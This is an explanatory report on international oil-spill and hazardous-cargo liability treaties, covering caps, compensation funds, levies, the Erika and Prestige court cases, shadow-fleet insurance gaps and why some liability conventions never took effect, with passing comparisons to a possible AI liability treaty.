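A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance or another guarantee up to the owner's cap. A government issues a certificate that names the insurer, and the ship carries it on board. Countries in the CLC must ensure that every such tanker using their ports is insured, even if it flies the flag of a country outside the treaty. Owners from nonmember countries therefore have a reason to comply, because they would otherwise lose access to many of the ports where they could sell their cargo. An AI company can serve customers abroad without passing through anything like a port, so an AI treaty would need to check insurance at some other point.

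Victims can sue the insurer directly. The insurer can't refuse to pay because the owner missed a premium or went bankrupt, though it can refuse if the owner deliberately caused the spill. Victims sue in a country where the damage occurred, so an oyster farmer whose beds are contaminated can normally sue at home. Under the nuclear treaties, victims usually have to sue in the reactor's country.

### One spill in numbers

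The owner's cap depends on the ship's gross tonnage, which measures its internal volume and not the weight of its cargo. For a ship of $T$ gross tons, where $T$ is more than 5,000, the cap in SDRs is

$$L = 4{,}510{,}000 + 631 \times (T - 5{,}000)$$

The shipowner's liability is capped at 4.51 million SDRs for ships of up to 5,000 gross tons. The cap rises with tonnage to a maximum of 89.77 million SDRs, which a ship reaches at about 140,000 gross tons.

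Suppose a tanker of 100,000 gross tons causes 300 million SDRs of damage in one country.

1. The owner or its insurer pays 4.51 million plus 95,000 × 631, or about 64.5 million SDRs.
2. The 1992 Fund brings the total up to its limit of 203 million, so it pays about 138.5 million.
3. The Supplementary Fund can bring the total up to 750 million, so it pays the remaining 97 million.

The oyster farmer's compensation depends on which treaties her country has joined. The table is based on her losing 40,000 SDRs, with the available money divided in proportion to the claims, as the treaties require.

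| Treaties joined | Total paid, millions of SDRs | Unpaid, millions of SDRs | Farmer receives, SDRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLC only | 64.5 | 235.5 | 8,600 |
| CLC and Fund Convention | 203 | 97 | 27,100 |
| Those two and the Supplementary Fund | 300 | 0 | 40,000 |

The Supplementary Fund can also speed up payment. While claims are still coming in, the 1992 Fund may pay only part of each claim in case the money runs out. The Supplementary Fund can then pay the rest without waiting for the final total.

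The treaty formula leaves oil receivers with most of the bill when a small ship causes a large spill. If a 5,000-ton tanker did 100 million SDRs of damage, its owner would owe 4.51 million and the 1992 Fund 95.5 million. Shipowners therefore agreed in 2006 to two voluntary schemes that increase their share without changing what victims receive. Under STOPIA, owners of small tankers repay the 1992 Fund until their own share reaches a maximum of 20 million SDRs. Under TOPIA, owners repay half of what the Supplementary Fund spends. In the 300 million example, the owner would repay 48.5 million, bringing its total to about 113 million and leaving receivers with 187 million.

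Despite these fears about small ships, shipowners have paid most of the cost so far, probably because most spills are small enough to stay under the owner's cap. A 2016 review found that they had borne 86%, according to IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025). The schemes call for a correction if either side bears more than 60%, but the parties took no action because claims from the large *Hebei Spirit* spill were still open. A second review covers the ten years to February 2026.

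Governments can also raise the treaty limits more easily than those in the nuclear conventions. A committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, can raise them by a two-thirds vote unless a quarter of the member states object within 18 months. In 2000 the committee increased the CLC and 1992 Fund limits by about half, and the new amounts took effect three years later. They have not changed since, so inflation has reduced their value for more than two decades.

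### How the levy works

A company contributes to the 1992 Fund if it receives more than 150,000 tons of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. The count includes oil received by its subsidiaries in the same country, so a company cannot avoid the levy by splitting its deliveries among them. Governments report the quantities. After a spill, the Fund sets a charge per ton by dividing the money it needs by the total oil received in all member states.

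Suppose contributing companies in all member states received 1.5 billion tons of oil. To raise 138.5 million SDRs, the Fund would charge about 0.09 SDRs per ton, so a refinery that received 10 million tons would owe about 920,000 SDRs. If the refinery's country also belonged to the Supplementary Fund, whose members might receive a total of one billion tons, the refinery would owe another 970,000. Its total bill would be about 1.9 million SDRs, or 0.19 per ton. Since a ton of crude oil costs hundreds of dollars, the levy would have little effect on the price.

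The Fund does not hold enough money in advance for a spill of this size. For each incident, it spreads the first four million SDRs of its payments across all current contributors. Above that, it charges companies in countries that belonged to the Fund when the spill happened, based on the oil they received in the year before it. A refinery owes the same amount for this part even if it imports less oil after the spill or its country leaves the treaty.

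Like the planned American charge on nuclear suppliers, the levy does little to make companies careful. A refinery that hires only modern, well-run tankers pays the same per ton as one that hires old, poorly maintained ships, so inspections and insurance premiums have to discourage the use of unsafe ships.

The levy also makes membership cheap. If no company in a country receives more than 150,000 tons a year, nobody there pays into the 1992 Fund, but victims there can still claim. This helps explain why the fund has more than 120 member states, ten times as many as the CSC. The Supplementary Fund, by contrast, treats every member as if it received at least one million tons, and the government pays the levy on any shortfall. In the example, a country that imported no oil would owe 97,000 SDRs.

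### The American alternative

The United States never ratified the CLC or the Fund Convention. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 37,000 tons of crude oil in Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Many lawmakers thought the treaty limits were too low and did not want a treaty to override state laws, some of which set no limit on liability.

The Act makes the ship's owner and operator strictly liable, along with any company that has leased the ship and taken over its operation. Under the CLC, victims can sue only the registered owner. Congress set the original limit for large tankers at $1,200 per gross ton, so the owner of the 100,000-ton tanker would have owed up to $120 million. The original 1992 CLC limit for the same ship was 42.9 million SDRs, or about $60 million at the time.

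The American limit is also easier to break. It does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, and an employee's or contractor's conduct can be enough. American states can also impose their own liability. A federal trust fund pays costs above the owner's limit, originally up to one billion dollars per incident. Congress financed the fund with a tax on each barrel of oil, so the oil industry pays the costs above the shipowner's share, as it does under the treaties.

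The mutual insurers that cover most of the world's tankers refused to issue the guarantees the Act required, and some in the industry warned that tankers would stop serving American ports. New companies sold the guarantees, and tankers kept serving those ports. This is some evidence against the claim that an industry will leave if its liability rises, though few oil shippers could do without the American market.

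### What the Funds have paid

By 2025 the IOPC Funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about one billion dollars in compensation. They call the system "highly successful". Payments averaged only about six million dollars per incident, so most of this experience comes from moderate-sized spills. The limits were too low to cover the damage from a few large spills, including the *Prestige*. The Supplementary Fund has never had to pay.

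The Funds have also handled large numbers of small claims. After the tanker *Terranova* sank in Manila Bay in July 2024, the claims system had registered 21,028 claims worth 736 million pesos by November 2025, an average of about 35,000 pesos (600 dollars) each, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. Few of these claimants could have afforded a lawsuit, but they could submit claims at local offices. The *Terranova*'s insurer removed the wreck and helped the Funds handle claims. The ship in Singapore's *Marine Honour* spill was also insured, and the Funds had approved 248 of the 592 claims from that spill by November 2025.

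The 1992 Fund is less successful at recovering money from owners and insurers that fail to pay. The *Nesa R3* sank off Oman in 2013, and the Fund's case against its owner and insurer was still before the courts in November 2025. The Fund considered dropping the case because neither defendant had any assets, but its lawyers said that doing so would require notifying them and attending a hearing.

Strict liability is of little use if nobody can find the owner. In February 2024, the barge *Gulfstream* capsized and spilled oil off Tobago while under tow by the tug *Solo Creed*. The barge dated from 1974 and the tug from 1976, according to IOPC Funds (2024). A Tanzanian registry listed the owner as an individual living in Panama, but Panama reported that the person was a foreigner and that the tug was not on its register.

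### Tankers with false papers

Western sanctions on Russian oil have made this problem much larger. Many of the established mutual insurers can no longer cover ships carrying Russian crude. *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026), by the IOPC Funds secretariat, estimates that 600 to 1,100 vessels belong to the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned oil while evading normal oversight. Many are old, have unclear owners or lack proper insurance. An IMO database listed about 520 ships under false flags, and 14 countries had reported fraudulent registrations in their names.

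A false certificate undermines the insurance check in port. Members must normally accept certificates that other members issue, and a country that doubts an insurer's finances can ask to consult the issuing government. Consultation is little help if the certificate is forged or the named government has never registered the ship. In June 2024, the IMO published guidelines for verifying insurers. In a paper submitted to the IOPC Funds (2025), Türkiye attributes the guidelines to a growing number of ships with inadequate insurance or none.

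Insurance is harder to check on ships that pass a country without entering its ports. Lloyd's List reported that about a dozen shadow-fleet tankers a day used the English Channel, where international law gives them a right of passage. British authorities could ask them for insurance details, but the CLC's duty to check insurance applies only to ships that use ports or offshore terminals.

If the 100,000-ton tanker's insurance were worthless and nobody could find its owner, victims in a Supplementary Fund country could still receive the full 300 million SDRs. The 1992 Fund would pay 203 million instead of 138.5 million once victims had taken reasonable steps to recover from the owner and insurer. Refineries would pay the extra 64.5 million, including refineries in countries that refuse to buy Russian oil. Victims in a country that had joined only the CLC would probably receive nothing.

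The treaties contain no exception for sanctioned oil. A senior official told Insurance Day, in *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*, that the Funds would probably have to pay for a spill of sanctioned oil unless hostilities caused it. Neither the owner nor the Funds owe anything if an act of war causes a spill, and this exception matters because attacks on tankers have spread beyond the usual war zones.

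In January 2026, two shadow-fleet tankers carrying 48,000 and 116,000 cubic metres of crude oil got into difficulty in the Mediterranean and needed help from tugs. Neither caused a major spill. IOPC Funds (2026) reported no new incidents likely to involve the 1992 Fund between its November 2025 meetings and 25 February 2026.

Two Russian tankers, *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, both more than 50 years old, broke apart in a storm near the Kerch Strait on 15 December 2024, causing a serious oil spill. By November 2025, clean-up crews had collected more than 183,000 tonnes of contaminated sand and soil, but Russia had still not decided whether to claim from the 1992 Fund. Some Russian companies had owed contributions to the Fund for at least two years, so its rules would delay payment of any Russian government claim until those companies paid. This rule gives governments a reason to make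 their oil companies pay their contributions.

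## What did the Erika and Prestige spills do to the protection of other companies?

Two old tankers, the *Erika* and the *Prestige*, broke up off France and Spain within three years of each other. Each time, the cap on the shipowner's liability was less than 3% of the loss, and victims sought compensation from companies that the CLC normally protects. French courts made some of those companies pay. Spanish courts held the *Prestige*'s insurer liable for far more than the treaty cap, but English courts ruled for the insurer.

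| | *Erika* (1999) | *Prestige* (2002) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy fuel oil spilled, tonnes | 19,800 | 63,200 |
| Shipowner's cap, millions of euros | 12.8 | 22.8 |
| Cap and 1992 Fund together, millions of euros | 184.8 | 171.5 |
| Loss, millions of euros | about 500 | 885 |
| Shipowner's cap as a share of the loss | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The *Erika* loss is a rough estimate from ITIC's *Erika* (2024), a case note by an insurer of transport professionals. The *Prestige* loss is what Spanish courts awarded for pollution damage, before interest. The combined limit was 135 million SDRs for each spill, and the euro figures differ only because exchange rates moved.

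### The *Erika* claims

The *Erika* was a 25-year-old ship carrying fuel oil that the French company Total had sold to an Italian power company. It broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999. Victims had filed 7,331 claims for 388 million euros by October 2012 and received 129.7 million, according to IOPC Funds (2019). The ship's insurer provided 12.8 million of this.

The treaty money did not run out, because Total and the French government had agreed to claim only after everyone else. IOPC Funds (2011) reported that Total later settled the government's claim in full. Ordinary claimants still had to wait, because the 1992 Fund at first paid only half of each accepted claim and did not pay in full until 2003. Some claimants who disputed the Fund's assessments were in court for much longer, and six lawsuits for 10.4 million euros were still open in April 2013.

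### How recklessness removed the protection

French prosecutors brought criminal charges against Total, the ship's managers and RINA, the Italian classification society that had certified the *Erika*. Classification societies are private companies that shipowners pay to inspect ships and confirm that they meet technical standards. In France, victims can claim damages within a criminal trial, and about 80 did so in this one.

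The Erika defendants argued that France's 1983 pollution law conflicted with its treaty obligations because the ship had sunk outside French territorial waters. A Paris court convicted them in 2008 and awarded 192 million euros in damages. It held that none of them could rely on the CLC's protection.

In 2010, an appeal court upheld the convictions and raised the damages to 203.8 million, but it excused Total from paying them. A Total subsidiary had chartered the *Erika*, and the court treated the parent company as the real charterer, which put it on the CLC's list of protected parties. The court also found that Total had been careless in accepting the ship. Energia.gr's *Total loses appeal over 1999 Erika oil spill* reports that Total had failed to consider the tanker's age and ignored maintenance problems.

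France's highest court for such cases, the Cour de cassation, reversed the ruling on Total's civil liability on 25 September 2012. It accepted that Total was on the protected list. However, a company loses that protection if it causes damage recklessly, knowing that damage will probably result. The appeal court had thought Total's carelessness did not meet this test, but the Cour de cassation decided on the same facts that Total had been reckless and had known the risk. It reached a similar result for RINA, which it counted as a company performing services for the ship.

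Lawyers had thought this test almost impossible to meet, because companies rarely expect a ship they have chosen or inspected to sink. If a court can infer that knowledge from warning signs in a company's own files, a company that inspects ships carefully but ignores what it finds is more likely to lose its protection than one that never inspects them.

Little money changed hands as a result of the 2012 judgment. Total had already paid 171 million euros and RINA 30 million, and *France court upholds Total convictions over spill* (2012) notes that neither could have recovered these payments if it had won. ITIC puts RINA's payment at 35.8 million.

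### The award for ecological damage

About 13 million euros of the damages were for harm to nature itself, such as the deaths of tens of thousands of seabirds, separate from clean-up costs and lost income. The Fund does not pay for this kind of harm, because the treaties limit compensation for environmental harm to lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration.

The award therefore gave local authorities and conservation groups a reason to sue even if the Fund had met all their other claims. It also meant that a company without treaty protection could owe damages that neither the shipowner nor the Fund would owe. France wrote compensation for ecological damage into its civil code in 2016.

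### Waste law and the oil's producer

Mesquer, a small coastal commune, tried to recover its clean-up costs from Total companies under French waste law, which implemented an EU directive. The French courts asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive applied, and the Court answered in *Commune de Mesquer* in June 2008.

The court held that fuel oil on its way to a customer is a product, but becomes waste once it has leaked into the sea and mixed with water and sediment. Under the directive, those who held or produced waste must pay to dispose of it. National judges could treat a company that sold the oil and chartered the ship as an earlier holder of the waste if it had contributed to the risk of a spill, for example by choosing a bad ship.

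The court said that if the CLC prevents a claim against the owner or charterer, and the Fund has reached its limit or refused to pay, national law must make the producer of the oil pay the remaining disposal costs. The producer owes them only if its own conduct contributed to the risk of pollution.

Claims under waste law didn't require judges to find anyone reckless. Oil producers are not on the CLC's list of protected parties, and the EU itself had never joined the treaty. But waste law covers only the cost of removing and disposing of oil, so a hotel owner could not use it to recover the loss of a summer's bookings.

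### What the *Prestige* victims could claim

The *Prestige* began leaking off Galicia, in north-western Spain, on 13 November 2002. The Spanish authorities refused it shelter and ordered it out to sea, where it broke in two and sank six days later. The oil reached Spain, France and Portugal.

IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025) gives the final payment level as 15.22%. A fisherman with a proven loss of 40,000 euros would have received about 6,100 euros from the treaty money. Many Spanish victims did better because their government had advanced them compensation early. In France, the Fund paid claimants 30% of their proven losses because the French government had agreed to claim last.

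### The suits against the inspection company

Spain first sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had classified the *Prestige*, for negligence in New York. It said ABS's inspectors had missed corrosion and defective materials. The CLC's list of protected parties did not bind American courts.

Spain still lost. The trial court thought a duty to coastal states would conflict with the owner's duty to provide a seaworthy ship, according to ITIC's *Prestige*. In August 2012, an appeal court left that question open and ruled that Spain had not presented enough evidence of recklessness.

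France sued ABS in Bordeaux in 2010, and the 1992 Fund followed on 30 October 2012. ABS claimed the state immunity of the Bahamas, where the ship was registered. In 2019, the Cour de cassation rejected that defence in the French government's case. It said a classification society may share a state's immunity when it issues official certificates on that state's behalf, but not when it classifies a ship.

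ABS also relied on the *Erika* judgment, which had put RINA on the protected list even though RINA lost its protection in that case. ABS argued that if RINA was on the list, so was any other classification society, and that claims against ABS had to meet the CLC's six-year time limit. In February 2025, the Bordeaux court agreed that the CLC applied and dismissed both cases as too late, without a trial.

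Both claimants appealed. The Fund says that the list covers only people whose work on board is like that of a pilot or crew member, and that French law's ten-year limit applies. The Fund has little to gain even if it wins, because it has accepted that Spain's defeat in New York rules out recovering what it paid in Spain. That leaves a claim of 14.4 million euros.

### How Spanish courts reached the insurer

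In 2013, a court in La Coruña acquitted the Prestige's captain, Apostolos Mangouras, of environmental crime and awarded claimants no compensation. In January 2016, the Spanish Supreme Court overturned his acquittal and sentenced him to two years in prison. It also upheld the acquittal of the former head of Spain's merchant marine, according to Chambers' *The judgement of the Spanish Supreme Court on the Prestige oil spill*.

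The captain's conviction allowed the court to make the companies pay. The court held the ship's owner, Mare Shipping, liable without a cap. That was worth little by itself, but the owner had pollution cover of one billion dollars from the London P&I Club, a mutual insurer owned by shipowners. The court held the Club liable up to that amount.

Under the CLC, the Club still owed only the treaty cap of 22.8 million euros, which it had already deposited with the court. The claims for more relied on an article of the Spanish penal code that lets victims sue an offender's insurer. The Club argued that it owed the states nothing beyond the CLC amount.

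In December 2018, the Supreme Court set the damages, which came to 1,439 million euros after corrections. Of this, 554 million was for purely environmental and moral damage, which the Club had to pay but the Fund did not. The Club's policy limit was about 855 million euros.

### The English arbitrations

The Club's policy required disputes to go to arbitration in London. It also had a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the Club owed nothing until the shipowner had paid the victims. Mare Shipping could not pay, so the clause made the $1 billion policy useless to the victims.

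In 2013, a London arbitrator ruled that Spain and France were claiming under the policy and so had to accept its terms. The states carried on in the Spanish courts. *Court rules in favour of London P&I Club in oil spill case* (Gangcuangco, 2023) reports that in 2022 the EU Court of Justice held that the arbitration could not prevent recognition of the Spanish judgment. The English High Court still refused to enforce that judgment in 2023, and Judiciary UK (2024) summarizes the appeal that followed. Spain now has no way to collect the money in Britain.

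The Club also wanted protection against enforcement elsewhere. In early 2023, arbitrators ordered the states to compensate it for ignoring the arbitration clause. The Court of Appeal set those awards aside, but on 28 October 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored them with small changes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Full Steam Ahead* (2026) explains that the states must repay the Club's past legal costs and, if anyone enforces the Spanish judgment against the Club, pay it an equal sum.

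Suppose Spain persuaded a court in another EU country to seize 100 million euros of the Club's money. Under the English ruling, Spain would then owe the Club the same amount. The Club might struggle to collect from a state, but Spain still has little reason to seek the seizure. González (2026) reports in *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige* that nobody has yet set the amount Spain owes the Club.

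Insurers and shipowners celebrated the latest Prestige judgment as protection in future spills, according to La Voz de Galicia's *La última sentencia del Prestige blinda a la industria frente a acciones* (2026). They have some reason to, because many marine insurance policies contain similar clauses. Victims can still claim from an insurer up to the CLC cap.

### Why low caps put pressure on the protected list

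When the liability cap is far below the loss, a judge faces victims with proven claims, a liable party that owes almost nothing more, and a richer company whose conduct may have contributed. The easiest way to compensate the victims is to interpret that company's protection narrowly or judge its conduct harshly. Judges seldom face this choice, because most tanker spills cost less than the treaty limits.

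The *Prestige* fits this explanation better than the *Erika* does. The Fund eventually paid ordinary *Erika* claimants in full, so the French courts were probably reacting to Total's conduct as much as to a lack of money. Not all judges react this way. The New York courts refused to make ABS pay for the *Prestige* spill, and the Bordeaux court applied the protected list's time limit even though doing so left France with no claim.

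The two cases also show that victims may not be paid even when a court finds a way around the treaty. Total did business in France, depended on its reputation there and paid. The London Club's assets were in a country whose courts would not enforce the Spanish judgment. If an AI treaty had a low cap and protected a cloud company much richer than the developer, victims could also ask courts to find a way around it, and whether they were paid would again depend on where the cloud company kept its assets.

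### The case for keeping to the cap

Insurers reply that these judgments slow compensation. An insurer that knows it owes at most 22.8 million euros can start paying within weeks. If a court might later hold it liable for 855 million, the insurer has to contest every finding of fault. It may also refuse to issue the certificates tankers need, or charge far more for them. The International Group of P&I Associations, whose members insure most of the world's tankers, raised the Spanish judgment with the Fund's member states in *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2016).

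The *Prestige* case provides some evidence for this argument. Insurers normally pay claimants directly, but the London Club's lawyers warned that Spanish courts might not count such payments toward the cap. The Club therefore deposited the money in 2003, and the Spanish court did not distribute it until after the 2018 award, when the sums in dispute were 37 times the deposit.

The Funds also depend on courts applying the treaties uniformly, because oil companies in one country pay for spills in another. If national courts recognize new kinds of loss or reopen assessments, the Fund has to hold back money for longer. But the Funds do not defend protection for everyone: they sued ABS, and their member states agreed in April 2025 that the CLC does not govern such claims.

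The argument about speed is strongest for small claimants, who need money soon and could not afford a lawsuit. It is much weaker for someone who receives 15% of a proven loss, even if the payment comes quickly.

### What governments changed

Governments responded mainly by making more money available for compensation. Ten months after the *Erika* sank, they agreed to raise the CLC and Fund limits, but the increase took effect a year after the *Prestige* spill, too late to apply to it. They adopted the Supplementary Fund protocol in May 2003. Shipowners offered their voluntary repayment schemes partly to keep governments from reopening the treaties. International and EU rules also removed single-hulled tankers like the *Erika* and *Prestige* from service sooner than planned.

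The Supplementary Fund's 750 million SDRs would have covered all 885 million euros of pollution damage from the *Prestige*. They would have been worth about 950 million euros at the exchange rate used for the spill's combined limit. Most of the 1992 Fund's members have not joined the Supplementary Fund, and their current limit would cover only 29% of that damage.

The shipowner's own share has changed much less. For a ship the size of the *Prestige*, the current cap is 28.4 million SDRs, or about 4% of the pollution damage from that spill. Governments also left the protected list and the recklessness test unchanged. A working group considered a wider revision of the treaties, but governments abandoned the revision in 2005. Twenty years later, India proposed a conference to revise the 1992 Fund Convention, according to IOPC Funds.

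## Why do some liability conventions wait decades or never take effect?

Governments adopted the CLC less than three years after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground, and it took effect in 1975. In 1996 they adopted the HNS (Hazardous and Noxious Substances) Convention, which applies the same design to chemicals, gas and other dangerous cargoes. It will take effect on 29 November 2027, 31 years later. Other liability treaties have not yet taken effect, and one from 1962 probably never will.

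### What the HNS Convention will pay

The convention covers more than 2,000 substances, including acids, fertilizers and liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to the IMO. It provides compensation for deaths, injuries, fires and explosions as well as pollution. As in the oil regime, the ship's registered owner pays first, up to an insured cap. A new HNS Fund, financed by companies that receive hazardous cargo in bulk, then raises the total to as much as 250 million SDRs, about 360 million dollars.

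For bulk cargo, the owner's cap is 10 million SDRs for a ship of up to 2,000 gross tons. For a larger ship of $T$ gross tons, up to 50,000, it is

$$L = 10{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}500 \times (T - 2{,}000)$$

Above 50,000 tons the cap rises more slowly, to a maximum of 100 million SDRs. For packaged cargo, all these amounts are 15% higher.

Suppose a chemical tanker of 30,000 gross tons explodes in a port and causes 400 million SDRs of damage, of which 150 million is for deaths and injuries. The owner or its insurer pays 52 million SDRs, whereas the owner of an oil tanker that size would owe about 20 million for a spill under the CLC. The HNS Fund adds 198 million, bringing the total to 250 million. Claims for death and injury have priority on up to two thirds of the money, so these victims receive full payment. Everyone else shares the remaining 100 million and recovers 40% of their losses.

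The shipowner is not liable if the shipper failed to disclose that the cargo was dangerous and the shipowner had no reason to know. The fund still pays, but the convention does not make the cargo's owner liable.

*The 2010 HNS Convention* (Walton, 2026), a guide for a marine insurer's clients, notes that the treaty does not cover plastic pellets or a ship's own fuel. When the container ship *X-Press Pearl* caught fire off Sri Lanka in 2021, pellets covered the beaches. Sri Lanka could not have claimed for them under the treaty even if it had been in force.

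### Why states would not ratify the 1996 text

The 1996 HNS Convention required governments to report both bulk imports, as they do for oil, and dangerous goods that arrived in packages, such as drums of solvent inside containers. *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (IMO, 2018) calls this a heavy burden and lists it first among the reasons states did not join.

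Another problem was that the 1996 text charged the LNG levy to whoever held title to the gas, which could be a trading company in a country outside the treaty, where the fund might be unable to collect. Finally, states failed to submit the cargo reports that the convention required on ratification and every year afterwards. The treaty could take effect only once its members received enough cargo, and without the reports the IMO could not tell whether they did.

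In 2010 governments adopted a protocol to fix these problems. States no longer count packaged goods, and companies that receive them pay no levy. The fund still covers damage from packaged goods, so bulk importers pay for accidents on container ships, and the higher cap on shipowners' liability for packaged cargo offsets only part of this. LNG receivers now owe the levy unless the titleholder agrees to pay it and does so. A state must submit a cargo report to join. If it later stops reporting, the fund will pay claims there only for death and injury until the reports are up to date.

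### Sixteen more years

Even after the fixes, only eight states had ratified by early 2026. Skuld's *HNS Convention*, a marine insurer's guide, says entry into force depended on states finding an acceptable way to handle cargo reporting and the collection of contributions.

The levy also gives a country a reason to let others join first. The fund's general account covers most chemicals and bulk solids, and the IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) puts the first 12 members' cargo in that account at about 49.5 million tonnes. To raise 100 million SDRs from that cargo, the fund would have to charge about two SDRs per tonne, so a company that received a million tonnes would owe about two million SDRs. If membership grew until the account held 200 million tonnes, the same company would owe 500,000. The charge in the earlier oil example was only 0.09 SDRs per ton because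 far more countries share the cost.

To take effect, the protocol needed at least 12 states, four of them with large merchant fleets, and at least 40 million tonnes of general-account cargo. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified together at an IMO meeting in April 2026. They received 27.8 million tonnes of this cargo in 2025, while the eight earlier members received only 21.6 million. If either Belgium or the Netherlands had stayed out, the total would have fallen short. The IMO confirmed on 29 May 2026 that the members had met all the conditions.

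Finland became the thirteenth party to the 2010 HNS Protocol when it ratified on 30 June 2026, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026). Nine of the parties are EU members, and the other four are Canada, Norway, South Africa and Türkiye. Germany cited a 2017 EU Council decision on ratifying in the Union's interest, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. European coordination may therefore explain the timing of ratifications better than the protocol's changes to the convention do.

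The United States, China and Japan are not members of the HNS Convention, and neither are Panama and Liberia, which register much of the world's shipping. This limits which victims can claim, but any ship that brings HNS cargo to a member's port still needs an insurance certificate, whatever its flag. The IMO expects about 65,000 ships to need one.

### The treaty for nuclear ships

In 1959 a working group of the United States Academy of Sciences predicted about 300 nuclear-powered ships by 1970. The Paris and Vienna Conventions exclude reactors that power ships, so governments adopted a separate treaty in Brussels in May 1962.

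The *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships* (Tractatenblad, 1968), printed in full in the Dutch treaty gazette, makes the operator licensed by the ship's flag state strictly and solely liable. Liability is capped at 1,500 million gold francs per incident, even if the operator was at fault. Each franc is 65.5 milligrams of 90% pure gold, so the cap equals about 88 tonnes of pure gold, worth roughly 100 million dollars at the official price of the time, or 20 times the minimum in the Vienna Convention. The flag state decides how much insurance the operator must hold and pays whatever the insurance does not cover, up to the cap. Victims can sue in either the flag state or the country where they suffered the damage, which gives them more choice than the other nuclear treaties do.

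Governments disagreed about whether to include nuclear warships. Handrlica (2019) describes both sides in *The Rijeka Draft of a Convention on the Liability of Operators*. Britain led a large group of states that wanted to include them, because most nuclear vessels would belong to navies and could contaminate a harbour as badly as a cargo ship could. The United States and the Soviet Union replied that an accident on a warship was a matter between governments, and they did not want foreign courts judging their navies. The final text includes warships, but foreign courts cannot seize them or hear cases about them.

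Twenty-eight of the 50 delegations voted for the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, the only countries then operating nuclear vessels, voted against it. The Americans did so even though the treaty included the high liability cap they had wanted whether or not insurers could cover it. The Scandinavian countries abstained mainly because the cap was so high. For at least a decade, it exceeded all the cover that insurers could offer.

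The *Convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships* needed only two ratifications, but one had to come from a state that operated or licensed a nuclear ship. The Dutch Treaty Database lists six states that ratified or acceded: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lebanon, Madagascar, the Netherlands, Portugal and Syria. None of them had a nuclear ship.

INLEX attributes the treaty's failure to take effect to the dispute over warships. That dispute explains why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed out, but not why West Germany signed without ratifying. West Germany had no nuclear navy, and it ran the nuclear cargo ship *Otto Hahn* from 1968 to 1979. Portugal ratified in 1968, so West Germany could have brought the treaty into force by ratifying it.

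Handrlica's other explanations fit West Germany better. Only four nuclear-powered civil cargo ships ever operated, and their governments could negotiate access to foreign ports one country at a time. The United States made such agreements for the *Savannah*, starting with Greece in June 1962, and West Germany made them for the *Otto Hahn* with the Netherlands, Liberia, Portugal, Argentina and Brazil. These agreements used much the same liability rules as the treaty. The *Otto Hahn* also visited Morocco, Iran and Togo without an agreement, so its owners had little need for a worldwide convention.

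A narrower nuclear treaty from the same period took effect in less than four years. Under the *Convention relating to Civil Liability in the Field of Maritime Carriage* (1971), a shipowner that carries nuclear material is not liable for a nuclear accident if a reactor operator already is. The treaty settled a conflict between existing treaties, required no new fund, and relieved shipowners of a risk.

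### Four dormant treaties and one that took effect

The following four treaties all make a private operator or company liable without proof of fault. None of them was in force by 2025.

- The Council of Europe's Lugano Convention of 1993 covers damage from almost any professional activity that is dangerous to the environment, and it sets no cap. Nine states signed it, but none ratified it. The European Union adopted its own directive on environmental damage in 2004, which left EU members with less reason to join.
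- The Basel liability protocol of 1999 covers international shipments of hazardous waste. The exporter is normally liable until the disposal company takes over. The protocol needs 20 ratifications and has about a dozen, almost all from developing countries.
- The Kiev Protocol of 2003 covers industrial accidents that pollute rivers and lakes shared between countries. It followed a cyanide spill from a Romanian gold mine in January 2000, which killed fish far down the Tisza river in Hungary. Hungary has ratified the protocol, but it needs 15 more ratifications.
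- The liability annex to the Antarctic environmental protocol, adopted in 2005, makes an operator pay for the clean-up if it causes an environmental emergency and fails to respond. All 28 states that had a vote on Antarctic matters at the time must approve it. About two thirds have done so, and any one of the rest can keep it from taking effect.

Governments adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur protocol in October 2010 to deal with damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms that cross borders, and it entered into force in March 2018. It has 55 parties, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol*.

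This protocol requires much less of states than the oil treaties do. IISD's *Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress for LMOs Enters into Force* (2018) explains that states must require operators to respond to damage, for example by containing it. Its civil liability provisions let states largely rely on their own law. The protocol creates no fund and sets no common amount of insurance. Its entry into force is therefore weak evidence that states would accept a treaty that makes their companies pay fixed sums to foreign victims.

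### What the failures have in common

The table compares these treaties with the oil regime. The entries on disasters and insurance are rough judgments.

| Treaty | Disaster in the previous five years | One industry with insurers ready | What it covers | Cargo reports for a levy | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLC and Fund Convention | Yes | Yes | Oil from tankers | Crude and heavy fuel oil | 1975 and 1978 |
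| HNS | No | Yes | Over 2,000 substances | Many cargoes | 2027 |
| Nuclear ships | No | No | One type of ship | None | Never |
| Lugano | No | No | Most dangerous activities | None | Not by 2025 |
| Basel protocol | No | No | Hazardous waste shipments | None | Not by 2025 |
| Kiev | Yes | No | Accidents on shared waters | None | Not by 2025 |
| Antarctic annex | No | Partly | Emergencies in Antarctica | None | Not by 2025 |
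| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur | No | No | Modified organisms | None | 2018 |

A recent disaster gets governments to negotiate a treaty, but it does not make them ratify it. The Kiev Protocol followed a recent spill, yet Romania, where the spill began, has not ratified it. The 1971 treaty on carrying nuclear material took effect quickly without a disaster. The oil treaties followed a spill, but they could also build on the industry's voluntary agreements. It is impossible to tell from this one case whether those treaties would have succeeded without the spill, or without an industry prepared to pay.

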